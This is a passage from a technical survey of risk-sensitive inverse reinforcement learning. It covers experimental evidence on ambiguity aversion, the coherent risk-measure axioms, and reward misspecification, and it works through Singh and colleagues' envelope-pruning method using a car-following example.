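Spectral measures can't represent caution about unknown odds, such as the preference for the known urn in Ellsberg's example. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a model in 1989 that can. Their decision maker has a set Q of possible probability distributions and judges each action by the least favorable one. In terms of costs, the decision maker minimizes

max_{q ∈ Q} Σ_i q(i) h(Z(i))

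where h is a curve applied to the cost. If h is a straight line, this is exactly the risk-envelope formula. Evidence for maxmin expected utility therefore supports the envelope, but it supports a coherent measure only if the curve is close to straight.

*The Descriptive and Predictive Adequacy of Theories of Decision Making Under Uncertainty/Ambiguity* (Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti, 2008) compared this model with eleven others. In an ordinary Ellsberg experiment, subjects may avoid the unknown urn because they suspect that the experimenter has rigged it. Hey and colleagues instead used a bingo blower, a glass-sided box in which a jet of air keeps pink, blue and yellow balls moving. Everyone could see the balls, but nobody could count them when there were many. One group saw 10 balls, which they could count, a second saw 20 and a third saw 40.

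The 48 subjects each made 162 choices between lotteries that paid −£10, £10 or £100 depending on the color of a ball. They received a £10 fee and played one of their chosen lotteries for real. Hey and colleagues fitted every model to each subject separately and also held back the last 10 or 20 choices to test predictions. For the maxmin model, they fitted a minimum probability for each color. If the minimums are 0.15, 0.4 and 0.25, the remaining 0.2 goes to whichever color has the worst prize. With a straight utility curve, the model values a lottery as a mixture of its mean and its worst case, like the mixture that fitted Allais's choices.

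In the 2008 version of the analysis, maxmin expected utility did almost as well as ordinary expected utility, and two other models did better than both. In the final 2010 version, maxmin was one of the three best models overall. The other two were its opposite, maxmax, in which people judge each lottery by the most favorable distribution in the set, and a blend of maxmin and maxmax. Maxmax violates subadditivity unless the set contains only one distribution. So the experiment supports the idea that people consider a set of probabilities, but not that they all judge by the worst one. It also doesn't test monotonicity, because Hey and colleagues left out every pair in which one lottery was clearly better.

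The main rival description is prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and can be cautious about some risks while seeking others. *An experimental test of prospect theory for predicting choice under ambiguity* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2014) found that it predicted choices under ambiguity better than maxmin, maxmax and the blend did. Its record is mixed when the odds are known. Most of Harrison and Swarthout's students treated a loss out of money they had just received as a smaller gain, which contradicts the theory.

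### Adding a constant and changing the stakes

The last two rows of the table test translation invariance, under which adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the choice. The final amounts were the same in both cases, but in one the student could lose €10 already received, and in the other no outcome was a loss. A coherent measure implies the same choice in both cases, whether applied to the final amounts or to the changes. Yet 78% of the students took the safe option when they could lose money, compared with 62% when they could not. The gap is modest but statistically significant (p = 0.04).

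Trautmann and Wakker found a similar shift with unknown odds. They gave 45 students in Tilburg a choice between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds, once with red as the winning color and once with black. Then they replaced the gains with losses, sized so that each student would mind the loss as much as they would value a gain of €10. Losing on black is the same as winning on red with a constant subtracted from both outcomes, so a coherent measure that favors the known urn for gains must also favor it for losses. On average the students chose the known urn 1.49 times out of two for gains but only 1.20 times for losses, which does not differ significantly from indifference.

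This weakens the case for using maxmin-style caution in IRL, where the demonstrator faces costs, though such caution may suit driving better than most tasks. Trautmann and Wakker cite earlier work by Viscusi and O'Connor, who found that people tended to prefer unknown odds for losses but to avoid them when the loss was unlikely, as most collisions would be.

Positive homogeneity is harder to judge from these experiments. It requires that a person who would risk $100 to gain $123 would also risk $100,000 to gain $123,000, which many people would surely refuse. Rabin thinks the falling value of an extra dollar explains little about small bets but probably explains much of people's aversion to large ones, because money matters more to someone who has become poor. This matters when a learner uses demonstrations with small costs to predict choices with large ones.

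The failure of Yaari's theory doesn't show that people violate homogeneity, because a person can value money nonlinearly and still satisfy it. Harrison and Swarthout describe a utility function of the form U(x) = x^(1−r)/(1 − r), where a larger r means more caution. With r = 0.5 and undistorted probabilities, a coin toss between $0 and $100 is worth a certain $25. A toss between $0 and $1,000 is worth $250, as homogeneity requires. But a toss between $1,000 and $1,100 is worth about $1,049, not the $1,025 that translation invariance requires.

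### Gambling on losses and long shots

A coherent measure also can't represent some common kinds of risk seeking. Suppose a person would rather risk losing $100 on a coin toss than lose $50 for certain, and doesn't care which side loses. The risk of losing $100 on heads is then below 50, and so is the risk of losing $100 on tails. But both bets together on a single toss lose exactly $100 whichever way the coin lands. Subadditivity therefore requires their separate risks to add up to at least 100, so no coherent measure fits this person.

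According to *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, experiments with one-off decisions indicate that people are typically risk-averse over gains and risk-seeking over losses. The paper therefore models the demonstrator with a value function that curves differently for outcomes above a reference point (gains) than for those below it (losses). A coherent risk measure has no reference point, so it can't distinguish a driver who sees a delay as a loss from one who sees it as a smaller gain.

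The same argument applies to long shots. In a raffle with 1,000 tickets at $1 each and a single $500 prize, someone who would happily buy any one of the tickets assigns each purchase a risk below zero. By subadditivity, buying all 1,000 would also have a risk below zero, even though it loses $500 for certain. A coherent measure can explain why someone buys a particular ticket, for instance because they believe its number is lucky, but not why they would happily buy whichever ticket they were offered.

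### The axioms as standards for robots

Majumdar and Pavone argue for the axioms without relying on how people behave. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover possible costs, including those of crashes and repairs. The risk measure sets the size of the deposit, so each axiom becomes a rule about deposits. Subadditivity, for example, means that the deposit for two robots together should be no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.

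They also require law invariance and add a sixth axiom, under which combining two costs that always rise and fall together does not reduce risk. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are the spectral risk measures, so the proposed standard for robots is narrower than the model Singh and colleagues use for people.

The argument has gaps even for robots. Majumdar and Pavone justify positive homogeneity by saying that scaling the costs only changes their units. But converting dollars to cents doesn't change the stakes, and the axiom also applies when the stakes really increase a hundredfold. A rule such as exp(C/10), with C in dollars, isn't positively homogeneous, yet it can be rewritten for cents without changing any decision. Majumdar and Pavone themselves question subadditivity for low-level control. A humanoid robot's cost might combine its torso tilt and gaze error, and because the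 robot can't perform the two tasks separately, it's unclear what the risk of each alone would mean. The features in a driving cost, such as closeness and harsh braking, raise the same difficulty.

The argument for the axioms concerns what a designer or regulator should require. Someone who gambles to avoid a sure loss may be making a mistake by that standard, but a robot that has to predict them needs to expect the gamble. Majumdar and Pavone also suggest choosing a robot's risk measure by learning the spectral measure that best explains how people judge risk. A learner that searches only among coherent measures will find one for any demonstrator, even one who violates the axioms, and will attribute any behavior the measure doesn't explain to the costs or to noise. The envelopes it infers for drivers therefore can't show that the drivers obey the axioms. A better test, used by Hey and colleagues,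 is to hold back some choices and see whether a model without those axioms predicts them better.

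## What a risk-neutral learner infers from cautious behavior

A learner that assumes risk neutrality can explain caution only through the costs. Take the driver who minimizes CVaR at α = 0.25 behind a leader that brakes one time in ten, and who therefore hangs back by 0.4. The learner knows that braking has probability 0.1, but not how heavily the driver weighs closeness against lagging. So it multiplies the braking cost by an unknown factor k and looks for the k that makes 0.4 the best gap. The expected cost is now

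0.9u² + 0.1k(1 − u)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9u = 0.1k(1 − u), so

k = 9u/(1 − u)

and u = 0.4 gives k = 6. The learner concludes that the driver minds being close to a braking leader six times as much as lagging behind, when in fact the driver gives the two equal weight.

The factor of 6 comes from the risk envelope. As long as braking is the worse outcome, this driver's CVaR is the expected cost with the probability of braking raised from 0.1 to 0.4. This gives braking 4 times its true weight and driving on 2/3 of its true weight (0.6/0.9), and the ratio of 4 to 2/3 is 6. Expected cost depends only on the product of each outcome's probability and cost, so the learner can move the whole distortion from the probabilities to the costs.

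Noise in the driver's choices provides little evidence of the mistake. With k = 6, the expected cost is 1.5(u − 0.4)² + 0.36, while the driver's CVaR for gaps below 0.5 is (u − 0.4)² + 0.24. The constants don't affect the choice probabilities, and the learner can compensate for the factor of 1.5 by lowering β by a third. The two models then differ only for gaps above 0.5, where the CVaR rises faster, and a fairly consistent driver rarely chooses such gaps.

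### When the leader changes

Suppose the same driver now follows a leader that brakes with a different, known probability p. The learner keeps k = 6 and predicts a gap of

u = 6p/(1 + 5p)

The driver chooses 4p until it reaches 0.5, then stays at 0.5 over a wide range of p. The last column of the table gives the k that a learner would infer from that leader alone.

| Braking probability | Predicted gap, k = 6 | Driver's gap | k inferred from this leader alone |
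|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1 |

The prediction is off by only 0.03 behind the calm leader, but it is badly wrong behind the leader that brakes 30% of the time. This is because the learner's penalty on closeness applies at every gap, while the driver's extra weight on braking disappears at a gap of 0.5, where both outcomes cost the same. If a robot kept the predicted gap of 0.72 for the driver, the driver's CVaR would be 0.52 and even the average cost would be 0.39, instead of 0.25 for both.

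The wrong factor also causes mistakes when nothing is uncertain. The driver would choose a guaranteed closeness cost of 0.1 over a guaranteed lagging cost of 0.3. A robot using k = 6 would count the closeness as 0.6 and choose the lag.

### Why a good fit proves little

In this example, any gap strictly between 0 and 1 has some k that explains it. Sequences of decisions have the same problem if the cost function is flexible enough. If the action the demonstrator takes in each state has a cost of zero and every other action has a cost of 1, the demonstrated policy has an expected cost of zero and is optimal, whatever the demonstrator's real reasons were.

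A similar trick works for noisy behavior. If π(u | x) is the probability with which the demonstrator takes action u in state x, set

C(x, u) = −log π(u | x)

In the causal entropy recursion with β = 1, the soft minimum V is then zero in every state, so Q equals C and the model reproduces π exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that under noisy optimality without the soft minimum, any policy that gives every action some probability is also the noisily optimal policy for some reward.

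*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the common term "well-specified" to mean that some reward in the learner's class reproduces the demonstrator's behavior. A risk-neutral learner with flexible costs can meet this definition for a very cautious driver and still get the driver's costs wrong.

One kind of behavior does give the error away in a single environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a person may accept a gamble after winning €1,000 and refuse the same gamble with nothing in hand. They asked 15 participants, drawn from their lab, what they would do at each point of a five-step task with money as the reward. For 10 of them, the answer in a given state depended on how much they had already collected. A cost that depends only on the current state and action can't explain this,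 except as indifference or noise. (Nor can a coherent measure of the remaining cost, because money already won is a constant and translation invariance removes it.)

### Several environments, or few features

If the learner sees the driver behind two leaders, with braking probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, one value of k has to explain both gaps. Matching the first gap requires k = 6, and matching the second requires k = 2.3. The least-squares fit is about 3.5, which predicts gaps of 0.28 and 0.60 instead of the observed 0.4 and 0.5. The misfit is now visible in the training data, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't remove it.

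The designer might respond by adding a feature for the type of leader. Each type then gets its own k and the fit is perfect again, but the learner has no basis for predicting the gap behind a third type. Varied environments expose the wrong assumption only if the cost function has to stay the same across them.

Some transfer failures have nothing to do with risk. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) used simulated demonstrators who followed the learner's noisy model exactly. After 100 demonstrations in small random environments, each learner had to plan for 1,000 new ones with the same rewards but different dynamics. The worst-case loss was 0.18 for a learner that had seen only one environment and 0.03 for one that had rotated through ten that differed roughly equally. When the ten differed unevenly, rotation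 reduced the loss only from 0.24 to 0.20, while choosing the most informative environments reduced it to 0.13.

Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, and it never shrinks. If the demonstrator model is wrong, the guarantees include an additional error proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is in expectation. The cautious driver is far from optimal by this measure, with an average cost of 0.18 when 0.09 was possible.

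### Theory of wrong demonstrator models

Skalse and Abate study the general problem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The demonstrator turns a true reward into behavior by one rule, while the learner assumes another rule and finds a reward that would produce the same behavior under it. Skalse and Abate ask which differences between the two rules leave the inferred reward essentially correct.

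According to Skalse and Abate (2024), a learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error in its model of the demonstrator. A learner that assumes noisy optimality can recover the correct ranking of all policies only if it is wrong about nothing except β. Recovering just the best policies has a weaker requirement, that the demonstrator give every action some probability and most often take the action with the lowest expected cost. The cautious driver fails even this requirement, because the most common gap is 0.4 and the gap with the lowest expected cost is 0.1.

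*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures these errors with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. It shows that if the learner's transition probabilities or discount factor are wrong by any amount, the learner can't guarantee that the distance between its inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5, a distance at which two rewards are close to unrelated.

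Neither analysis covers risk-averse demonstrators, which Skalse and Abate leave to future work. But the result on transition probabilities is relevant. For gaps below 0.5, the cautious driver acts like a risk-neutral one who believes the leader brakes 40% of the time, so a learner that assumes 10% has, in effect, the wrong transition probabilities for this driver.

A tiny error can do so much damage because a learner can shift costs between outcomes without changing their expected value. Suppose a cost function adds 9 to the cost of one gap if the leader brakes and subtracts 1 if it drives on. At a braking probability of 0.1, the change in expected cost is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so no behavior in that environment can reveal it. At 0.11 the change is 0.1, which is more than the whole expected cost of driving optimally at p = 0.1. If the cost function added 900 and subtracted 100 instead, the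 change at 0.11 would be 10.

The same construction shows why even a correct demonstrator model doesn't guarantee transfer to new probabilities. These worst-case results rule out a guarantee for a learner that may choose any reward function, but they don't measure how large errors usually are. A learner restricted to u² and (1 − u)² could never produce the strange costs in the last paragraph. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards like this might avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

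With only two features, a risk-neutral driver's weights would transfer perfectly from one leader to another. The failure in the table therefore comes entirely from assuming the wrong risk attitude.

### How error grows with the mismatch

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. They describe the reward by a vector of parameters θ and assume that the data would identify θ if the demonstrator model were correct. They measure the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another.

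Their first, negative result is that with continuous actions, for any data set there is a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state, whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data, and for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. But this demonstrator is contrived, since it departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data.

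The positive result requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in θ, with curvature at least c. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Then

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(true behavior ‖ assumed behavior)]

where θ̂ is the inferred parameter vector and θ* the true one. The right-hand side averages over the states that the demonstrator visits, so a better model of the demonstrator gives a smaller bound on the error. The concavity condition is plausible but not universal, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

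Even with the true costs, a risk-neutral model of a cautious driver centers its predictions on 0.1, while the driver's choices center on 0.4. For large β, the KL divergence is about 0.09β, so the mismatch grows as the driver becomes more consistent. Risk neutrality is a small modeling error only for demonstrators who are mildly cautious or very noisy, and a bound of this kind is of little use for others.

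Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who underestimated randomness or cared too little about the future, using small grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The reward error grew steadily with the KL divergence. They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play toward a policy trained to imitate these people.

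These conditions were favorable because the learner had to infer only one unknown number in each task and none of the simulated demonstrators was risk-averse. Skalse and Abate also object that parameters that are close together can still produce opposite rankings of policies. The two sets of results are compatible because one covers the worst case for arbitrary reward functions and the other covers the average case for a few identifiable parameters.

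Ignoring a demonstrator's bias can also reduce a learner's accuracy more than the bias itself does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with various biases in random decision problems and a driving task. When the learner knew the type of bias, its accuracy varied somewhat from one bias to another. Assuming noisy optimality instead reduced accuracy far more than any of those differences. In one of their examples, a short-sighted agent settles for a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond its planning horizon, and the learner wrongly infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

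### When a risk-neutral model is good enough

Someone who only wants to predict a driver's behavior can reasonably ignore whether the caution is in the costs or in the risk measure, if the predictions concern the same environment as the demonstrations. In that environment, the fictional driver with k = 6 keeps the right gap.

The reply still holds under some changes of circumstance. Suppose the driver is in a hurry and the cost of lagging doubles to 2u², while the braking probability stays at 0.1. Both the learner's model and the driver's CVaR give a gap of 0.25. They agree because, for CVaR and every other spectral measure, the extra weight on an outcome depends only on the probabilities and on how the outcomes rank by cost. If neither changes, the risk measure has the same effect as multiplying each outcome's cost by a fixed factor. The predictions can differ when the ranking changes. If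 the cost of lagging falls to u²/4, the learner predicts a gap of 0.73, but the driver chooses 0.67, where the two outcomes cost the same.

Risk attitude also stops mattering when each action has a deterministic outcome. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for increasing utility functions, and it holds for coherent measures because the risk of a guaranteed cost is the cost itself. But this helps a risk-neutral learner only if the demonstrations also come from a deterministic setting. Costs inferred from cautious behavior under uncertainty are still wrong when the uncertainty is removed, as in the choice between a guaranteed lag and guaranteed closeness.

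Some recent work tries to rely less on a correct model. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) considers the case where none of the learner's policies can copy the demonstrator exactly, and aims for a policy that performs well under every reward in a given class. This covers a cautious demonstrator only if the expected value of some reward in the class reflects their caution. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead learns how behavior relates to rewards, which requires training examples with known rewards.

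The extra parameters of a risk-sensitive model are a disadvantage when people are risk-neutral, as in Tung and colleagues' simulation. The case for them is strongest when the probabilities will change, when a different outcome may become the worst one, or when a robot will use the inferred costs to make its own decisions. Driving often involves all three. Singh and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to real drivers' behavior and found that the risk-neutral one did worse, especially when a collision was possible.

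## Inferring the risk measure from single decisions

In the simplest case for a risk-sensitive learner, there is a single decision and the learner already knows its costs. It only has to infer the demonstrator's risk envelope Q, the set of probability distributions over which the demonstrator takes the worst expected cost. Singh and colleagues' learner starts with every possible distribution and uses each observed action to discard some that can't belong to the envelope.

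Let g_j(x, u) be the cost of taking action u in state x if disturbance j happens, for j = 1, …, L. The demonstrator solves

τ* = min_u max_{q ∈ Q} Σ_j q(j) g_j(x, u)

The inner maximum is the risk of action u, and τ* is the risk of the best action. Singh and colleagues assume that Q is a polytope, a set with flat sides and finitely many corners, or vertices. The learner doesn't need to know the number of vertices or the true probabilities.

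### What one optimal action reveals

At the minimum of a smooth function, the derivative is zero. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend this rule to problems with constraints, such as a limit on how far a driver can hang back. For a demonstrated action u* in state x*, they imply that the envelope contains a distribution v with two properties:

- Under v, the expected cost of u* is τ*, so v is one of the worst distributions in the envelope for this action.
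- Someone who simply believed v would have no reason to change u* slightly, because the expected cost under v has zero slope there.

If several vertices tie for the worst, v can be an average of them. In the following-gap example, a worst-case driver hangs back by 0.5, where both outcomes have a cost of 0.25. This gap is justified if the leader brakes with probability 0.5, which is the average of the two vertices, but not if the leader is certain to brake or certain to drive on.

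The learner knows the costs and the action, but not v or τ*. It therefore considers every distribution with the second property and looks for the one under which u* is most expensive:

maximize Σ_j v(j) g_j(x*, u*)

subject to v(j) ≥ 0, Σ_j v(j) = 1, and Σ_j v(j) ∂g_j(x*, u*)/∂u_i = 0 for each component u_i of the action

If a component is at its upper limit, the slope may also be negative, because the demonstrator might have gone further if they could. At a lower limit, the slope may also be positive. The problem is linear in v, so it is a linear program.

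Call the maximum τ′. The demonstrator's own v is among the candidates, so τ′ is at least τ*. And no distribution in the envelope gives u* an expected cost above τ*, because τ* is already the worst case. Every q in the envelope therefore satisfies

Σ_j q(j) g_j(x*, u*) ≤ τ′

This inequality defines a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. If the demonstrator chose the best action, the whole envelope lies on that side, so the learner can rule out every point on the other side.

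### The following-gap example

Suppose the driver hangs back by 0.4. If the braking probability is q, the expected cost of a gap u is u² + q(1 − 2u), and its slope is 2(u − q). The slope is zero at u = 0.4 only if q = 0.4, so the linear program has a single candidate. It gives

τ′ = 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

and the half-space is

0.16(1 − q) + 0.36q ≤ 0.24, or q ≤ 0.4

The driver's choice shows that they never consider a braking probability above 0.4. The range from 0 to 0.4 is exactly the envelope of a driver who minimizes CVaR at α = 0.25 when the leader brakes one time in ten. But only the upper end of the range affects the choice here, so a driver who considers only 0.4, or anything from 0.2 to 0.4, would keep the same gap.

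To test the lower end, the learner needs a state in which the outcome is worse for the driver when the leader drives on. Suppose the driver then has to follow the leader onto a toll road and pay 1 whatever the gap, so the cost is 1 + u² if the leader drives on and (1 − u)² if it brakes. The first cost is always at least as high as the second, so the driver plans for the lowest braking probability they consider. The CVaR driver chooses a gap of 0, the firm believer stays at 0.4, and the driver with the range from 0.2 to 0.4 chooses 0.2. The table lists the cuts that follow from different observations.

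| Road | Observed gap | Cost if leader drives on | Cost if leader brakes | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | q ≤ 0.4 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| Toll | 0.4 | 1.16 | 0.36 | q ≥ 0.4 |
| Toll | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.64 | q ≥ 0.2 |
| Toll | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |

A gap of 0.5 produces no cut because both outcomes then have the same cost, so every distribution gives the same expected cost. An envelope that still covers the whole simplex can therefore belong to an extremely cautious driver or to one whom the learner has barely observed. Majumdar and colleagues met this problem in their driving game, where one participant's envelope still covered almost the whole simplex after training. They thought this person might need more training data.

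### The pruning algorithm

With many demonstrations, the learner repeats the same step:

1. Start with the whole simplex as the estimate of the envelope.
2. Take the next demonstration and solve the linear program to find τ′.
3. Keep only the part of the estimate that satisfies the new inequality.
4. Return to step 2 until there are no demonstrations left.

To predict an action in a new state, the learner solves the demonstrator's problem with the estimate in place of Q. It can do this after any number of demonstrations, so the algorithm also works while data are still arriving. With no data, it treats the demonstrator as a worst-case decision maker.

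The estimate always contains the true envelope, so the learner never underestimates the risk that the demonstrator assigns to an action. It may overestimate that risk, because a cut doesn't always reach the envelope. Suppose the leader can also brake gently, at a cost of (0.5 − u)². A gap of 0.4 is now the best choice both for someone who expects hard braking 40% of the time and no gentle braking, and for someone who expects gentle braking 80% of the time and no hard braking. The expected cost is 0.24 for the first person and 0.04 for the second. The learner can't distinguish them from the gap alone, so it has to use 0.24.

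The linear program can use earlier cuts by searching only the current estimate of the envelope instead of the whole simplex, because the demonstrator's v belongs to the true envelope and so also lies in the estimate. If earlier demonstrations had already limited the probability of hard braking to 0.2, the maximum would fall from 0.24 to 0.14 and the new cut would remove more.

Among the envelopes that fit the data, this method chooses a very large one, so it infers a very cautious demonstrator. *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (Li, 2016) also avoids assuming a formula for the risk measure, but it selects the measure closest to a reference measure supplied in advance, among those that make the observed decisions optimal. It can also require law invariance. If braking is one of ten equally likely outcomes, this requirement rules out the driver who firmly believes its probability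 is 0.4. It also rules out the caution about unknown odds in Ellsberg's example.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Singh and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the estimate leads to correct predictions. The theorem covers a closed, bounded and convex region S of the state space and has three main conditions:

- Under every disturbance, the cost is strictly convex in the action and continuous in the state. Strict convexity ensures that each state has only one best action.
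- Under every disturbance, the cost has bounded level sets, so the actions that cost no more than a given amount can't stretch off to infinity.
- The learner sees infinitely many optimal demonstrations, and their states are dense in S, which means that some of them come arbitrarily close to any state in S.

The estimate shrinks with each cut and approaches a limit. According to the theorem, a learner that uses this limit predicts exactly the action the demonstrator would take in every state in S.

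The proof relies on the tighter cuts, in which the linear program searches only the current estimate. After the cut for the newest demonstration, the distribution v that solves the program remains in the estimate, and no other remaining distribution gives u* a higher expected cost. Since the costs are convex, zero slope means that u* has the lowest expected cost under v. Any other action has a higher expected cost under v and therefore a higher risk, so the updated estimate reproduces the newest demonstration exactly. To extend this to an arbitrary state in S, the proof uses a series of demonstrations whose states approach it. The prediction is correct at each step of the series, so by continuity it is also correct in the limit.

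The theorem guarantees matching actions, but not recovery of the true envelope. If every demonstration comes from the ordinary road, the learner keeps the range from 0 to 0.4 however many it sees, even if the driver firmly believes in 0.4. This mistake does no harm on the ordinary road, but on the toll road the learner would predict a gap of 0 while the driver would keep a gap of 0.4. The theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to the toll road because it lies outside the region that the demonstrations cover.

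Singh and colleagues call their conditions restrictive. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so it can't be used to work out how many demonstrations are enough. When costs are not convex, the cuts still never remove part of the true envelope, but it is an open problem whether the predictions converge to the right actions.

### When the costs are unknown too

Usually the learner doesn't know the costs. Suppose they are a weighted sum of H features with unknown weights c(h), which are nonnegative and sum to one. The expected cost under v is then

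Σ_j Σ_h v(j) c(h) φ_h^[j](x, u)

where φ_h^[j] is the value of feature h under disturbance j. The unknowns now multiply each other, and the program is no longer linear. Singh and colleagues replace each product v(j)c(h) with a new variable z_jh, which makes it linear again. They require only that the new variables lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The rest works as before, except that the learner now prunes a set of matrices z, with a row for each disturbance and a column for each feature.

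If each entry z(j, h) is the product v(j)c(h), the row and column sums of z give v and c. Row j sums to v(j) because the weights c sum to one, and column h sums to c(h) because the probabilities v sum to one.

However, most matrices are not products of this kind. A product matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. This condition is not convex, so the linear program has to leave it out. The following-gap example has two features, lagging and closeness, each with a true weight of 0.5. The table compares the true products for a driver who hangs back by 0.4 with the linear program's solution.

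| | Lagging, true | Closeness, true | Lagging, program | Closeness, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader drives on | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Leader brakes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Column sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The program's solution puts weight on lagging only when the leader drives on, and on closeness only when the leader brakes. No real driver fits this, because each entry in a true matrix is a product, and a zero factor would make a whole row or column zero. The solution gives the gap of 0.4 a cost of 0.24, about twice the most that any true product matrix could give it (about 0.12), so the cut is much weaker than it should be.

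The learner can still use the pruned set of matrices to predict actions without separating the two unknowns, and in this example it correctly predicts a gap of 0.4. Separating them reduces the computation needed for later predictions and allows predictions in settings where only the costs or only the risk attitude stays the same. To separate them, Singh and colleagues compute the row and column sums at every vertex of the pruned set. The column sums give estimates of c, and the row sums give points whose convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains them) approximates the envelope.

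The paper suggests two checks on the result. The estimates of c should lie close together, and each vertex should be close to a rank-one matrix. In the following-gap example the first check fails. Lagging adds nothing to the cost function when the leader brakes, and closeness adds nothing when it drives on, so matrices with all their weight on one of these combinations satisfy every cut. The estimates of c, given by the column sums, then put all the weight on lagging in one case and on closeness in the other. More demonstrations on the same road wouldn't help, because each feature affects the cost under only one outcome and its weight always appears multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The method is more likely to recover c when every feature varies under every disturbance.

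### Tests on linear-quadratic systems

Singh and colleagues tried both versions on simulated demonstrators. In these tests the next state depends linearly on the current state and the action, and a disturbance decides which matrices apply:

x₁ = A(w)x₀ + B(w)u₀

The cost was quadratic in the action and the next state. The state had 10 dimensions and the action 5, and there were 3 possible disturbances. Singh and colleagues drew the entries of A and B at random. They formed the true envelope by taking the convex hull of random points in the simplex, which is a triangle for three disturbances.

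When the cost was known, the estimated envelope closely matched the true one after about 20 demonstrations. The error in predicted actions, measured on 30 separate demonstrations, fell sharply within the first 10. The experiment with an unknown cost used three random quadratic features and 200 demonstrations. The estimated envelope was again close to the true one, and the estimated weights clustered tightly around their true values.

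These tests favor the method, partly because the simulated demonstrators followed the assumed model exactly. The dimensions also helped, since an action with five components gives five slope conditions, while three probabilities that sum to one leave only two unknowns. Unless some components are at their limits, the conditions normally leave a single candidate for v, so τ′ equals τ* and every cut touches the true envelope. A driver who controls only the gap and faces three possible outcomes gives looser cuts, as in the gentle braking example. With three unknown features there are nine products but still only five conditions, which is probably one reason the second test used ten times as many demonstrations.

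Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the known-cost test on six random pairs of systems and demonstrators, with 30 runs of 100 demonstrations for each. The method could converge quickly, but some runs were slow because many demonstrations were redundant. The direction of a cut depends only on the costs of the demonstrated action under each disturbance, and the linear program sets only the cut's depth. A demonstration with costs similar to earlier ones therefore tends to cut where the learner has already cut. Chen and colleagues reduced the delays by choosing disturbances likely to produce new directions.

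### Noise and changes of attitude

Every cut is permanent, so a single bad demonstration can't be undone. Suppose a driver who normally hangs back by 0.4 gets distracted and drifts to 0.3. The learner infers that q ≤ 0.3 and from then on predicts a gap of 0.3 on the ordinary road. Later gaps of 0.4 can't correct this, because in the basic version they only produce redundant cuts. In the tighter version, the linear program has no solution because no distribution left in the estimate justifies a gap of 0.4, which at least shows that something is wrong.

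In the basic version, the estimate for this driver depends only on the smallest gap seen so far, so more data makes it worse. If the driver's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the smallest of 20 gaps averages about 0.31, and the smallest of 200 averages about 0.26.

A lasting change in risk attitude causes the same problem. Majumdar and colleagues point out that if a demonstrator turns from risk-averse to risk-neutral halfway through, their method will still classify the demonstrator as risk-averse. The early cuts determine which changes the method misses. On the ordinary road, it misses a shift towards caution. If a driver first keeps a gap of 0.1 and later becomes more cautious, the learner is left with the range from 0 to 0.1. Chen and colleagues note that people also revise their beliefs about the disturbances as they observe them, whereas the method assumes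 that the envelope stays fixed.

Some methods handle noise by letting each demonstration violate the optimality conditions a little while keeping the total violation small. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, prove that existing methods of this kind can converge to the wrong parameters even with unlimited data. They instead look for the parameters whose optimal decisions lie closest to the observed ones, as in least-squares regression. For the distracted driver, this method would estimate the upper end of the range as the average gap, close to 0.4. Under suitable conditions, the estimates converge to the true parameters. Inverse problems of this type can be solved in polynomial time without noise but are NP-hard with it, so probably no algorithm solves every noisy case efficiently. One of their two algorithms tries out parameter values on a grid and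 is practical for at most four or five parameters, but a free-form envelope can easily have more.

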